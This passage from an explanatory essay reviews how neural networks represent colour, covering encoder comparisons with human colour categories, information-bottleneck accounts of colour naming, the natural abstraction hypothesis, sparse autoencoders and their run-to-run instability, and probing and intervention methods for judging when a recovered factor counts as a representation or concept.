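Here ρ₁ is the rank correlation between network and categories, ρ₂ between network and CIELAB, and ρ₃ between categories and CIELAB. If all three were 0.6, for example, the partial correlation between network and categories, controlling for CIELAB, would be 0.375.

| Encoders | Correlation with categories | After removing CIELAB distance |
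|---|---|---|
| Masked autoencoders | 0.67 | 0.46 to 0.47 |
| Two original CLIP models | 0.53 to 0.56 | 0.19 to 0.21 |
| Best of all encoders except masked autoencoders | 0.58 | 0.28 |

A masked autoencoder learns by rebuilding hidden parts of a picture. Of the four kinds of training in the study, this is the closest to compression alone. In all 11 encoders, the early layers matched the human colour categories fairly well, but the match weakened towards the output in every network except the masked autoencoders. This suggests that much of the structure is already present in the pixels, and that networks trained on other objectives gradually lose it. Igali and Shamoi caution that the encoders also differ in data and size, so the objective may not be the cause.

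Controlling for CIELAB distance may also leave some simple colour geometry in place, because it does not remove RGB distance. The 86 categories are defined by ranges of hue, saturation and intensity, which are simple functions of RGB, and a network trained to reconstruct RGB pixels is likely to preserve RGB distance. A baseline of raw RGB values would show whether the masked autoencoders' advantage has anything to do with human categories.

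The objective seems to matter more for colours in real scenes. Igali and Shamoi trained probes to name the colours of the object and the background in photographs of objects. In the encoders trained on captions, the object's colour was easier to decode than the background's by 12 to 14 percentage points. In the masked autoencoders, the difference was at most 2 points. It makes sense for networks trained on captions to attach colour to objects, since captions usually describe objects, whereas a network that rebuilds pixels has to reproduce the background just as much.

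Ehab and colleagues tested whether encoders match the smallest colour differences that people can see. The colours that look identical to a given colour form a roughly elliptical region around it, whose size and direction vary across colour space. The researchers calculated these regions for 18 hues at four levels of chroma, using CIEDE2000, a formula fitted to human judgments. For each reference colour, they sampled 250 colours inside the ellipse and 250 outside it, then selected the 250 of these that an encoder coded as most similar to the reference. The score is the number of colours that are both inside the ellipse and among the encoder's 250, divided by the number that are in at least one of those two groups.

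Across more than 50 encoders, the best score was about 0.22 out of 1, and Ehab and colleagues conclude that human-like thresholds do not emerge from current training. But choosing 250 of the 500 colours at random would put about 125 inside the ellipse and score 125/375, or 0.33, while a score of 0.22 means that only about 90 were inside. Straight-line distance in CIELAB, which ignores the shape of the ellipse, should score about 0.86 when the ellipse is twice as long as it is wide. It is hard to see why dozens of encoders would score below chance, which would mean treating visibly different colours as closer than nearly identical ones. The calculation may differ from its published description, so these scores are poor evidence of how far the encoders are from human vision.

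The similarity maps in the same study show that, around each reference colour, the encoders' codes change faster in some directions than in others. These directions partly follow the human ellipses. The agreement is clearest for encoders such as DINOv2, which learns from photographs without labels.

Networks trained on photographs can therefore develop a rough colour geometry under almost any objective, and networks trained on text can develop a fainter one. How closely they match people in detail varies much more, and the best objective depends on the human data used for comparison. Training with captions gives the closest match to similarity judgments, and training on reconstruction gives the closest match to graded categories.

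### Colour words as compression

Researchers have also used compression to explain human colour categories. Languages divide colours among a limited number of words, and Zaslavsky and colleagues proposed in 2018 that they do so efficiently. *Cultural evolution via iterated learning and communication explains efficient color naming systems* (2023) describes their account, which uses a principle called the information bottleneck.

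A speaker has a colour in mind and chooses a word, and a listener uses the word to work out the colour. Let *M* be the speaker's mental representation, *W* the word and *U* the actual colour. The mutual information *I*(*M*; *W*) is the number of bits the word carries about the speaker's representation, and measures the complexity of the naming system. *I*(*W*; *U*) is the number of bits the word gives the listener about the colour, and measures accuracy. An efficient system minimises

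*I*(*M*; *W*) − γ *I*(*W*; *U*)

The weight γ sets the value of accuracy. At a low γ, one word for everything is best, and a higher γ favours more words. (The usual symbol is β, but a higher β in a VAE means stronger compression, while a higher γ here means weaker compression.)

*Efficient human-like semantic representations via the Information Bottleneck principle* (2018) describes the mental representation as a probability distribution over colours, based on their positions in CIELAB, so a speaker thinking of one orange also gives some weight to similar oranges. For example, suppose there are only four colours, equally common and arranged in a ring: red, yellow, green and blue. Each mental representation gives 70% probability to the colour itself and 15% to each neighbour. A language with two words, each covering two colours, has a complexity of 1 bit.

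| What the two words cover | Accuracy with blurred representations | Accuracy with exact representations |
|---|---|---|
| Red or yellow; green or blue | 0.39 bits | 1 bit |
| Red or green; yellow or blue | 0.12 bits | 1 bit |

If colours are represented exactly, compression does not favour a word for warm colours over a word for "red or green". The preference depends entirely on the blur between neighbouring colours, which comes from CIELAB in the full model. The theory starts with a geometry of colour based on human vision rather than deriving one from compression.

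The model also requires a measure of how often speakers have to communicate each colour. Frequent colours count for more in both averages, so it helps to divide them more finely. *Color naming reflects both perceptual structure and communicative need* (2018) gives both inputs a role.

Zaslavsky and colleagues tested the account on the World Color Survey, which records how speakers in 110 non-industrialised societies name the 330 Munsell chips. The model has few parts, yet the naming systems came close to its theoretical limit, and its optimal systems often closely resembled real ones. However, the 2018 version in *Efficient human-like semantic representations* estimated each language's colour frequencies from that language's own naming data, so they were not an independent prediction.

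Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2021), in *Communicating artificial neural networks develop efficient color-naming systems*, trained pairs of networks to play a colour-discrimination game. The networks developed colour-naming systems that balanced accuracy against complexity in much the same way as human languages do. This efficiency depended on discrete messages, which act as a bottleneck. When the networks could send continuous messages, their systems became more complex and less efficient. Chaabouni and colleagues conclude that efficient colour categories do not depend on specific constraints of human biology.

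That conclusion holds only for the communication, because their networks received colours in CIELAB coordinates. *Towards Human-Like Emergent Communication via Utility, Informativeness, and Complexity* also uses CIELAB coordinates, and takes them, the colour frequencies and the noise from Zaslavsky and colleagues' model.

Critics also question whether communication causes colour categories. De Vries and colleagues note that infants react to colour categories before they can speak, that some animals do too, and that one patient could still categorise colours after losing the ability to name them. They suggest that models of communication succeed because they take into account how useful different colours are, and that this usefulness would also shape a visual system that recognises objects. They acknowledge that the evidence about infants and animals is disputed. Early categories may also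 differ from the ones that words later follow.

Other researchers accept that colour naming is efficient and ask how languages reach that efficiency. Gyevnar, Dagan and colleagues (2022), in *Communicative Efficiency or Iconic Learning*, describe an argument that learners favour only simple systems, so the pressure to be informative must come from speakers using the language. The simplest system has a single word that covers all colours, so learning alone could remove distinctions that people need. *Cultural evolution via iterated learning and communication* attributes efficient naming to learning and communication together, since each generation learns the system from the last and also has to communicate with it.

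A bottleneck can also work without a perceptual space if something else defines which differences between colours matter. *Pareto-Optimal Clustering with the Primal Deterministic Information Bottleneck* compresses the average colour of each object in a collection of photographs, keeping information that helps predict which of 91 classes the object belongs to. This groups colours that suggest the same objects, whether or not they look alike. The method found some recognisable colour classes, though the paper discusses shortcomings in them. The object classes it predicts are human labels. In both versions, compression limits how many distinctions are kept, and which ones are kept depends on what is being predicted and how often each colour occurs.

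## Whether the colour results carry over to other features

Researchers who look inside trained networks usually want to find features more complex than colour, such as whether a face is smiling or a sentence is sarcastic. The colour results are only a partial guide to these features, because colour is unusually easy to compress and to check.

### Why colour is a favourable case

Colour is already in the input, and a short formula converts RGB values to hue, so a network that merely preserves its input also preserves a colour wheel. The network would have to build a latent for "smiling" out of edges and shading, because no short formula computes it from pixel values. Colour also has only three dimensions, so an experimenter can sample the whole space, plot the codes and see what is missing. Finally, the colour of a large object covers many pixels, which gives it a large share of the reconstruction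 error.

Half the pixels in a 64 by 64 picture might show a wall that is either pure red or pure green, while four pixels show a distant traffic light that is also red or green. The squared RGB distance between the two colours is 2 per pixel, so rebuilding the wall in the wrong colour adds 2,048 × 2 = 4,096 to the squared error, while getting the light wrong adds only 4 × 2 = 8. The network's penalty is therefore 512 times as large for the wall as for the light, regardless of which matters more to a driver.

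Because of this difference in error, compression can keep the wall's colour and discard the traffic light's. If red and green are equally likely, the wall's colour has a variance of 1,024 and the light's has a variance of 2. A linear VAE drops any direction with a variance below β/2, so it would encode the wall and ignore the light at any β between 4 and 2,048. A plain linear autoencoder keeps the directions with the most variance, as many as fit in its bottleneck, so whether it encodes the light depends on what else varies. A fluctuation in the brightness of the whole picture would have as much variance as the light if its standard deviation were just 1.3% of the full range.

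Rarity has the same effect as small size, because training averages the error over all the inputs. A factor that recolours half the picture but appears in only one picture out of 512 adds no more to the average error than a four-pixel factor that appears in every picture. A loss that gave traffic lights extra weight would preserve them, but someone would have to choose that weight.

### The natural abstraction hypothesis

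If pixel counts decide what a network keeps, different networks might have little in common with one another or with people. But AI alignment researcher John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis predicts that many kinds of learner, including people and neural networks, will settle on similar compact summaries of the world.

The essay *Natural Latents* describes two tests for such a summary. The first is mediation, which means that once we know the summary, separate parts of a system give no further information about each other. The second is redundancy, which means that we can work out the summary from any one part. The energy of a sealed gas near equilibrium passes both tests. Once we know the energy, observing the molecules in one region gives no further information about those in a distant region, and we can estimate the energy from measurements in any region.

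One of the essay's arguments starts from how quickly people learn words. A one-megabyte image is a string of about 8 million bits, so there are 2^8,000,000 possible images. Learning an arbitrary division of them into dogs and non-dogs would take about that many labelled examples, but people usually need between one and five. Nearly all of their learning must therefore come from noticing patterns in unlabelled experience, which leaves only a few candidate meanings for a new word. People also agree on what "dog" means despite having seen different dogs, so the candidates must be patterns that anyone can recover from a typical sample.

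The essay does not apply its tests to colour, but the colour of a matte painted ball passes them fairly well. Under a single white lamp, brightness varies across the ball while the ratios between red, green and blue stay the same, so we can measure them from any patch. Given the ratios and the lighting, the small irregularities in distant patches are roughly independent. The ratios determine hue and HSV saturation but not value, so the tests separate colour from shading.

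They do not separate hue from saturation, because the essay treats two summaries that contain the same information as the same latent. In its gas example, any two of temperature, pressure and density determine the third, so all three pairs are equally natural. The choice narrows when the parts differ in some respects but not in others. If two pistons of gas push against each other, the gases can differ in temperature and density but must have the same pressure, so pressure alone is the shared latent. A curtain that the sun has bleached unevenly could single out hue in the same way, because if bleaching only mixes the dye's colour with white, the patches differ in saturation but have the same hue.

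Colour gives the hypothesis some support. Networks with very different training objectives develop a similar rough colour geometry, but most of them received the same red, green and blue channels from similar photographs, so each could have preserved the structure of its input. The fainter geometry in text-only models is better evidence because words do not contain RGB values, although the people who wrote them had human colour vision.

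A reader of the essay objected that its definition of a concept is circular, since collecting the statistics of dogs requires already knowing which things are dogs. The reply was that the problem resembles clustering. A clustering program assigns points to groups using the groups' averages, recalculates the averages from those points, and repeats. Each step depends on the other, but together they usually allow only a few solutions. The reader also pointed out that anyone who clusters animals by fur and bark has already chosen properties that suit dogs. The essay's answer is that dogs form a cluster under almost any wide selection of properties, including genome, face and bark, so the exact choice matters little.

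This answer is less convincing for colour categories. A colour has three coordinates rather than thousands of properties, and rescaling one of them changes which colours are close together. The colours in Belsten and colleagues' sparse code also depended on how many directions the code had.

The commenter also suggests that a good abstraction depends on what it lets someone do as well as what it describes. The four-pixel traffic light fits this view. In a still picture it fails the redundancy test, because no other region has to reveal its colour. But in a video the light helps predict when the cars will move, so a network trained to predict the next frames would be more likely to encode it. According to another comment, even if "good" is a natural abstraction, "seems good but is actually bad" is probably one too, so finding the right abstraction inside a network still takes work. Colour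 has the same difficulty, since orange paint under white light and white paint under orange light can produce identical pixels.

According to the essay's hypothesis, the set of possible abstractions is fairly small, and most learners will use the same ones most of the time. Researchers can test a version of this prediction by training several networks of the same kind and comparing what each one learns.

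### Compressing a network's own activations

Many such comparisons use sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which compress the activations of another network. At each layer, a language model represents every token (a word or part of a word) as a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. A single number often responds to several unrelated topics. One explanation is superposition, in which the model represents more features than it has numbers, so each feature corresponds to a direction and the directions overlap. The overlap causes little confusion if few features are present at once.

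An SAE's encoder converts the activations **x** into a longer list of latents **z**, nearly all of them zero. The decoder multiplies each active latent by its own learned direction and adds up the results to give **x̂**. Training minimises

‖**x** − **x̂**‖² + λ*S*(**z**)

where *S* is usually the sum of the latents. The common TopK variant keeps the *k* largest latents instead of penalising their sum. Belsten and colleagues' sparse coding of colours used the same kind of objective, without a trained encoder.

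Although the SAE's code is longer than its input, it can still be a form of compression. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, count the bits needed to send the code to someone who already has the decoder. If *L* of *D* latents are active, and the strength of each takes *B* bits, the code takes at most about

*L*(*B* + log₂ *D*) bits

because the sender also has to specify which latents are active. For an SAE trained on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, with 25,000 latents, 65 of them active and 7 bits per strength, this comes to 1,405 bits per token. Sending the model's 768 activations directly, at 7 bits each, takes 5,376. The comparison flatters the SAE, which reproduces only 93% of the variance.

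Making the code sparser does not always shorten it. At the extreme, an SAE could have one latent for every possible text of 128 tokens. Ayonrinde and colleagues give the length of this code as 13,993 bits, but their formula gives only about 2,006 (7 for the strength and 1,999 to specify the latent). That is still longer than the ordinary SAE's code, and the decoder would be impossibly large.

They also trained SAEs on handwritten digits and compared SAEs that had the same reconstruction error. The one with the shortest description had latents that looked like pen strokes. Sparser SAEs had latents close to whole digits, and denser ones had latents for small fragments. Choosing the SAE by description length, a compression criterion, selected parts that people recognise without using any labels.

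A sparse autoencoder (SAE) does not always learn the underlying factors in its data. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the data contain three colours and three shapes. An SAE can learn six latents, such as "blue" and "square", and use two at a time, or learn nine latents, such as "blue square", and use one at a time. Sparsity favours the nine combinations, even though the underlying factors are colour and shape.

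Ayonrinde and colleagues show that minimising description length can prevent such merging when the features are two yes-or-no properties with little correlation. The next table applies their method, which codes each latent separately, to the nine combinations of colour and shape, assuming all are equally common.

| Latents | Active at once | Bits, each latent coded separately | Bits, alternatives coded as a group |
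|---|---|---|---|
| Three colours and three shapes | 2 | 5.5 | 3.2 |
| Nine combinations | 1 | 4.5 | 3.2 |

When each latent is coded separately, the code for the nine combinations still takes fewer bits, because the six-latent code wastes more on impossible cases, such as an object that is both red and blue. Coding the three colours as one group of alternatives, and the three shapes as another, makes the two descriptions equally short, and the six-latent code then has the advantage because its decoder is smaller. Ayonrinde and colleagues suggest structured decoders that could save bits in a similar way. But a decoder with such groups builds in an assumption about how the factors are organised, so the separation of colour from shape would not come from compression alone.

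### Tests against known features

Researchers can test whether SAEs recover true features by creating the features themselves. In *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026) generated sets of sparse features and compressed each set with two different matrices, producing two artificial "networks" with identical content. These networks scored as very different on standard similarity measures. With 1,000 features and 100 neurons, for example, the paper's theory predicts a centred kernel alignment of only about 0.09.

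They then trained an SAE on each network's activations without showing it the original features. The SAEs' latents matched each other much better than the raw activations did. The match came close to the limit set by autoencoders trained on the true features, if the networks had enough neurons to make recovery possible.

The conditions were favourable because the features were uncorrelated and combined linearly, and each SAE had exactly as many latents as there were features. The score was based on linear regression, which gives the same result even if an invertible matrix mixes the latents used for prediction. It therefore shows that the features had become easier to decode, but not that each had its own latent.

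Liu and colleagues found a similar improvement in pretrained image encoders from the DINO and CLIP families. In that experiment, however, they trained the SAEs to reconstruct each encoder's activations from the other's as well as from its own, so the training partly encouraged better agreement between the encoders.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that reconstruction alone cannot distinguish two features that always occur together. If every lemon in the data is yellow and nothing else is, one latent for "yellow lemon" works as well as separate latents for "yellow" and "lemon", however much data there is. This obstacle is simpler than the impossibility theorem for independent factors, but overcoming it also requires extra assumptions or different data.

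### Different runs and different sizes

Nobody knows the true features in real language models, so researchers check whether separate training runs agree. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on identical data in the same order and changed only the random starting weights. They paired the latents from two runs and counted a pair as shared if their encoder directions and their decoder directions each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 (an angle of at most about 46°). That is a close match in a space with hundreds of dimensions, where random directions are almost perpendicular.

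The two SAEs trained on Pythia 160M, a small language model, shared 42% of their 32,768 latents. On Llama 3 8B, the SAEs had 131,000 latents and shared 30%. Across nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of the latents in a typical SAE had no match in any of the other eight. Many unmatched latents were still easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well. A clear description of a latent is therefore weak evidence that every run would find the same feature.

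These percentages depend on the SAE and how long it is trained. Paulo and Belrose report more agreement for smaller SAEs, for longer training, and for SAEs that penalise the sum of the latents instead of using TopK. Earlier studies of smaller SAEs on GPT-2 found that more than 90% of latents were shared. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability methods, recommends reporting stability across runs alongside reconstruction error.

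Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) partly defend SAEs in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents, and estimated how often each latent reappeared in another run. The average was about 75%, but many latents reappeared in almost every run, a smaller group in almost none, and few in between. The unstable latents were active on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for stable ones, and tended to respond to spelling fragments and punctuation. Removing stable latents damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones, a ratio chosen to allow for the unstable latents' lower activity.

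The directions of the unstable latents also lay in similar subspaces from run to run. Gerasimov and colleagues conclude that the runs often find the same region of activation space but divide it along different axes. PCA's axes in the chromatic plane are similarly arbitrary when all chromatic directions have equal variance. If the runs do share a subspace, it is safer to report that subspace than a single latent. But the unstable subspaces have an effective dimension of around 60% of the whole space, so even unrelated ones would overlap considerably.

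These results give mixed support to the natural abstraction hypothesis. Common features with a strong effect on the model recur in most runs, as the hypothesis predicts, but many rarer ones do not. SAEs trained on the same model's activations are also more likely to agree than different learners with different experiences, so this is an easier test of the hypothesis.

Leask and colleagues measured what smaller SAEs miss by inserting latents from larger SAEs into them. The SAEs were trained on GPT-2 and had between 768 and 98,304 latents. Adding a latent that had no close counterpart in the smaller SAE usually improved the reconstruction, which means the smaller SAE had lost information. For example, an SAE with 1,536 latents had a latent for the phrase "make sure" that the SAE with 768 lacked.

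| SAE | Error when the "make sure" latent is inactive | Error when it is active | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,536 latents | 2.23 | 2.52 | 0.29 |
| 768 latents | 2.70 | 3.29 | 0.59 |

The error rose in both SAEs, so text containing the phrase is harder to reconstruct in general, but it rose twice as much in the smaller one. On average, the pattern was similar for all 657 latents of the larger SAE that had no close counterpart in the smaller one. These measurements show compression losing features when space is limited, much as in the four-pixel traffic light example. Leask and colleagues measured reconstruction error, not the effects of losing each feature, so the results do not show that the lost features were important.

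Larger SAEs have the opposite problem, because one latent can combine several simpler ones. Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first, to break each direction into parts. A latent for Albert Einstein split into parts for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words beginning with a capital E. Given descriptions of the parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. But the parts accounted for only 55% of the variance in the directions.

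Leask and colleagues conclude that no single SAE size gives a list of features that is unique, complete and impossible to break down further. They advise researchers to choose a size that suits the task, and are unsure whether such a list exists. Paulo and Belrose regard an SAE as a useful way to divide up activations rather than a full list of the features a model really uses.

### Circles in language models

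A feature can span more than one direction. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) reports that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week in a circle and the months of the year in another. In Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, the circles also affect answers to questions that involve counting forward through days or months. If the days are evenly spaced, each is about 51.4° from the next, so counting two days forward from Saturday means turning about 102.9° to reach Monday.

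These circles are better evidence of learned structure than a colour wheel in an RGB autoencoder, because the spellings of "Saturday" and "Sunday" don't show that the days are adjacent. The models must have learned the order from how people use the words. However, they learned it while predicting the next word, not by compressing text through a bottleneck.

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar structure for colour in Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers wrote sentences that differed mainly in a colour and applied PCA to the model's activations. The colours formed a curved, bowl-like surface, which they call a manifold, with hue running around it and lightness as another dimension. The same model matched CIELAB only weakly in Loyola and colleagues' comparison. The structure is easier to see here because PCA on sentences that differ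 mainly in colour leaves out most of what else the model represents.

They also moved activations gradually between the average positions of different values, such as Wednesday and Thursday. The model's outputs changed smoothly, including when it named colours from their RGB codes. The model therefore uses these shapes to produce its outputs.

Whether the weekdays form a continuous circle is in dispute. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* reports that the circles reflect a continuous notion of time, but *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) challenges this. Activations for weekdays in ordinary text sometimes fall between the seven days, which could mean that the model represents intermediate times or that the surrounding text shifts all seven days together. To distinguish these explanations, *Spokes, not a Ring* takes nearly 50,000 passages ending in a weekday and replaces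 that day with each of the seven in turn, keeping the rest of the passage fixed. Colour would be a useful comparison because the colours between red and yellow exist and have their own names.

### Why sparse autoencoders split a circle

An SAE latent adds a variable, non-negative amount of one fixed direction, so a single latent traces a straight line outwards from a point. Four latents, one for each direction along two perpendicular axes, can reproduce every point on a circle with at most two active at once. If only one can be active at a time, each latent has to cover the part of the circle nearest to its direction.

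For a circle of radius 1, a point at an angle δ from the nearest direction then has a squared error of sin²δ. The table gives the average error for evenly spaced directions, and the largest sum of latents needed when two neighbouring latents combine to reproduce a point exactly. A single latent pointing straight at the point would need a sum of 1.

| Directions | Average squared error, one latent active | Largest sum, two latents active |
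|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.18 | 1.41 |
| 8 | 0.05 | 1.08 |
| 16 | 0.01 | 1.02 |

Adding directions lowers both the error and the penalty on activity, so an SAE with spare latents will tend to divide the circle into smaller and smaller pieces. There is no correct number of pieces. If the data cover the circle evenly, rotating all the directions by the same angle doesn't change the loss, so two runs can also divide the circle in different places.

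Bhalla and colleagues suggest that this freedom explains why SAEs differ between runs. A single circle would not be enough to explain the difference, because with four or more evenly spaced directions, every direction in one run is within 45° of a direction in the other. Their cosine similarity is then at least 0.71, just above the 0.7 threshold for decoder directions. Shapes that curve through more dimensions leave more room for the pieces to differ.

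Bhalla and colleagues tested how SAEs handle curved shapes by building artificial activations from 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres and spirals. A small group of latents represented each shape best when about four latents were active at once. With fewer, the SAE spread each shape over unrelated latents, and with many more, it used a large, partly redundant set. The SAEs they trained on Llama 3.1 8B, with at least 64 latents active at once, resembled the case with many active latents. For calendar years, some latents responded to the last digit, so their activity repeated every ten years, while others responded to the decade.

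The shape is still present in such a code, but a researcher who inspects one latent at a time will not see it. Bhalla and colleagues therefore looked for groups of latents that are often active together, or rarely active together, as latents for opposite sides of a circle would be. This method recovered groups for colours, temperature and political bias without using labels. They call it a workaround because latents that respond to several things at once make the groups unreliable.

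Splitting also makes interventions harder. Strengthening one latent for "red" pushes the activations outwards along a straight line and off the colour surface. To turn red into orange and then yellow, an experimenter would have to lower that latent while raising its neighbours in the right order and by the right amounts.

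## When a recovered factor counts as a concept

Showing that a network has the concept of hue takes several steps. The first is to show that a latent varies with hue, which means that the code carries information about hue. To say that the code represents hue, we also need to know that something uses the information, and perhaps that the code can be wrong. A concept must also do more, such as sort things into kinds. The colour experiments give good evidence for the early steps and very little for the later ones.

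### What a probe contributes

A probe learns from labelled examples, so its correct answers may depend partly on information from the labels that the encoder lacks. Suppose an encoder gave each of 300 colours an arbitrary code, so that similar colours had unrelated codes. A probe could memorise the hue for each code and correctly name the hues of all 300 colours in new pictures, but the link between codes and hues would come entirely from the labels.

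Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a check for this. They trained probes to predict each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, a language model. For the control task, they gave each distinct word a random part of speech, the same wherever the word appeared, and trained the same kinds of probe on these labels. A probe can learn random labels only by memorising them. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones.

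| Probe | Real parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes did equally well on the real task, but the largest did almost as well on meaningless labels, so its 97.3% is weak evidence about ELMo. In the colour example, the control would give each of the 300 colours a random hue. The memorising probe would score 100% on both tasks, so its selectivity would be zero. Testing it on colours it wasn't trained on would also reveal the memorisation.

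This check matters more for autoencoders than for most networks, because accurate reconstruction guarantees that some probe can recover hue from the code. Hewitt and Liang note that a flexible enough probe with enough data can learn any task from a code that loses no information.

Hue is a quantity rather than a category, so it needs a slightly different score. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) shuffles the target values at random, trains the probe again, and reports

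1 − (error on the real task) / (error on the shuffled task)

With evenly spread hues, a probe trained on shuffled values would be wrong by about 90° on average. A probe with an average error of 9° on the real hues would therefore score 0.9.

Shuffling all the labels can make the control too easy to beat. If every yellow in a test set is light and every blue is dark, a probe can tell them apart by lightness alone and still far outperform the control. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) addresses a similar problem in language models, where an internal state's position in a chain of reasoning reveals part of what the probes have to predict. One of its controls therefore shuffles labels only among states at the same position. A similar control for colour would shuffle hue labels only among colours of the same lightness. In the set of yellows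 and blues, this would leave every label unchanged, and the probe would no longer outperform the control.

Low selectivity can come from the code being probed as well as from the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a method that prompts the language model itself, and it reached 74% on random part-of-speech labels. This made it the least selective probe in the comparison by Hewitt and Liang's measure, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that a code cannot help a probe learn random labels. For example, a code that keeps every colour distinct makes it easier for any probe to memorise them.

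A control task also cannot show whether training produced the structure that a probe finds. Suppose an untrained encoder multiplies the RGB values by a random 3 × 3 matrix. Almost every such matrix is invertible, so some weighted sum of the three latents equals R − G exactly, and a linear probe can find it. On shuffled targets, the same probe would do little better than guessing the average, so it would pass the control even though the network had learned nothing. To rule this out, the experimenter has to run the probe on an untrained copy of the network and on the raw RGB values.

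### What an intervention adds

An intervention can show that a network uses the information a probe finds. For instance, when Pach and colleagues changed the codes inside FLUX, the finished pictures changed colour.

If editing a plain autoencoder's code changes the colour of its output, that is weak evidence that the network has a concept of colour. The decoder has no other source of colour, so the change shows only that the code stores colour for reconstruction, which the low reconstruction error had already shown. Strengthening a television's red signal also makes the picture redder, but that doesn't show that the television has a concept of red. An intervention can still show where the code stores colour and whether colour can change without altering shape.

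*Use and usability* (2026), which compares ideas of representation across several sciences and philosophy, suggests that well-formatted information in one brain area may not count as a representation if no other part of the system receives it. The decoder does receive the code, but uses it only to reconstruct the input. A second use would be better evidence that the factor is a concept. For example, a separate network could classify tomatoes as ripe or unripe from the same code. If changing the hue in the code from green to red changed the classification, the colour information would have a role beyond reconstruction, although the second network would have learned part of that role from its own training labels.

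Intervening on a factor also doesn't determine what to call it. Rotating the dull orange by 120° around the grey diagonal gives a green with RGB values (0.247, 0.804, 0.522). The table describes this one change in three ways.

| Description | What changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| HSV | hue rises by 120° | saturation, value |
| Opponent axes | red–green falls by 0.84, yellow–blue by 0.41 | light–dark |
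| RGB | red falls by 0.56, green and blue each rise by 0.28 | the sum of the three |

The decoder receives the same numbers whichever description the experimenter prefers.

### Choosing among descriptions

The observer supplies the name, but some names fit better than others. One test is whether a description correctly predicts the latent's value for colours the observer has not yet measured. Suppose a latent equals R − G, and an experimenter measures it only for pure hues between red and green. Its value falls steadily from 1 to −1, so "this latent encodes hue" and "this latent is a red–green axis" fit the measurements equally well. For pure blue, extending the straight line in hue predicts −3, while the red–green axis correctly predicts 0. For the pink (1, 0.5, 0.5), which has the same hue as red, the hue description predicts 1, while the red–green axis correctly predicts 0.5.

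Another test is whether a factor shortens the description of the network's code. Pach and colleagues' formula for FLUX needs the codes of eight anchor colours. If the code is a shifted and stretched copy of the RGB cube, four are enough (black, red, green and blue), because the others can be calculated from them. For example, the code for yellow would be the code for red plus the code for green minus the code for black. If this rule also worked for cyan, magenta and white, the RGB description would be shorter and lose nothing. Opponent axes are weighted sums of RGB, so they would give an equally short description, or a shorter one if each latent followed one axis. But this comparison treats the definitions of the axes as given, and a different starting vocabulary could change which description is shortest.

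The parts of a good description should also be separately controllable. When Fraser and Wielopolski deleted the latent they had assigned to red, cyan degraded as much as red, so "red–cyan axis" was the better name. To justify the name "hue", an experimenter would need to find a simple change to the code that shifted hue by the same angle at any saturation without changing saturation. In an opponent code, the changes to the two chromatic latents needed to shift hue by a given angle depend on the starting colour.

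These tests sometimes cannot single out one set of factors. If all directions in the chromatic plane have equal variance and training favours no particular axes, two runs may divide the plane along different axes, just as different runs of a sparse autoencoder learn some different features. In that case, the name should be no more specific than "chromatic plane".

### Conditions for representation

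It takes very little for something to carry information. Tree rings carry information about a tree's age, as *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) points out, and nobody thinks the tree needs a mind for this. *Is there a future for AI without representation?* (2025) notes that a rock and a thermometer both convey information about temperature, but only the thermometer has the function of indicating it. Even then, the thermometer may represent temperature only for the person who reads it. As the paper uses the terms, a representation can be false, unlike information.

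In 2023, Harding turned similar ideas into three criteria for when a language network represents a property, and *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses them. The network's activations must carry information about the property, the network must use that information for its task, and the activations must be able, at least in principle, to misrepresent the property.

A colour plane in an autoencoder meets the first two criteria. Whether it meets the third depends on what the plane is supposed to represent. The code can misrepresent the colour of the pixels, because the training task is to return the input's colours. If noise in a VAE shifts the code for a shade of orange so far that the decoder returns green, the result is an error by that standard. The training sets no such standard for the paint on a wall, because nothing in it connects the code to the paint. When bluish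 light makes orange paint produce olive pixels, the task requires a code for olive.

*Use and usability* describes another source of error, which depends on the format of the information rather than on a task. If only linearly decodable information counts as usable, the mistakes of the best linear decoder can count as misrepresentations. By this standard, an exact list of RGB values misrepresents the hue angle, because no weighted sum of the values gives the angle, even though a short formula recovers it perfectly. Most people would attribute this mistake to the decoder rather than to the RGB values.

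*Representation in large language models* drops the third criterion. Harding wanted representation to explain why a system succeeds and misrepresentation to explain why it fails, but the paper argues that neither explains anything on its own, so the test need not include the possibility of error. On this view, the autoencoder's colour plane already represents pixel colour. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* studies a more demanding kind of representation, in which later processing must respond to what a state is about as well as to its position in a statistical space. A decoder responds only to the numbers it receives, but so does any layer of any network, and it is hard to say what more a layer could do.

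### Conditions for a concept

We usually expect more of a concept than of a representation. A person with the concept of red can sort things into red and not red, and can combine red with other concepts to think of a red lemon without having seen one.

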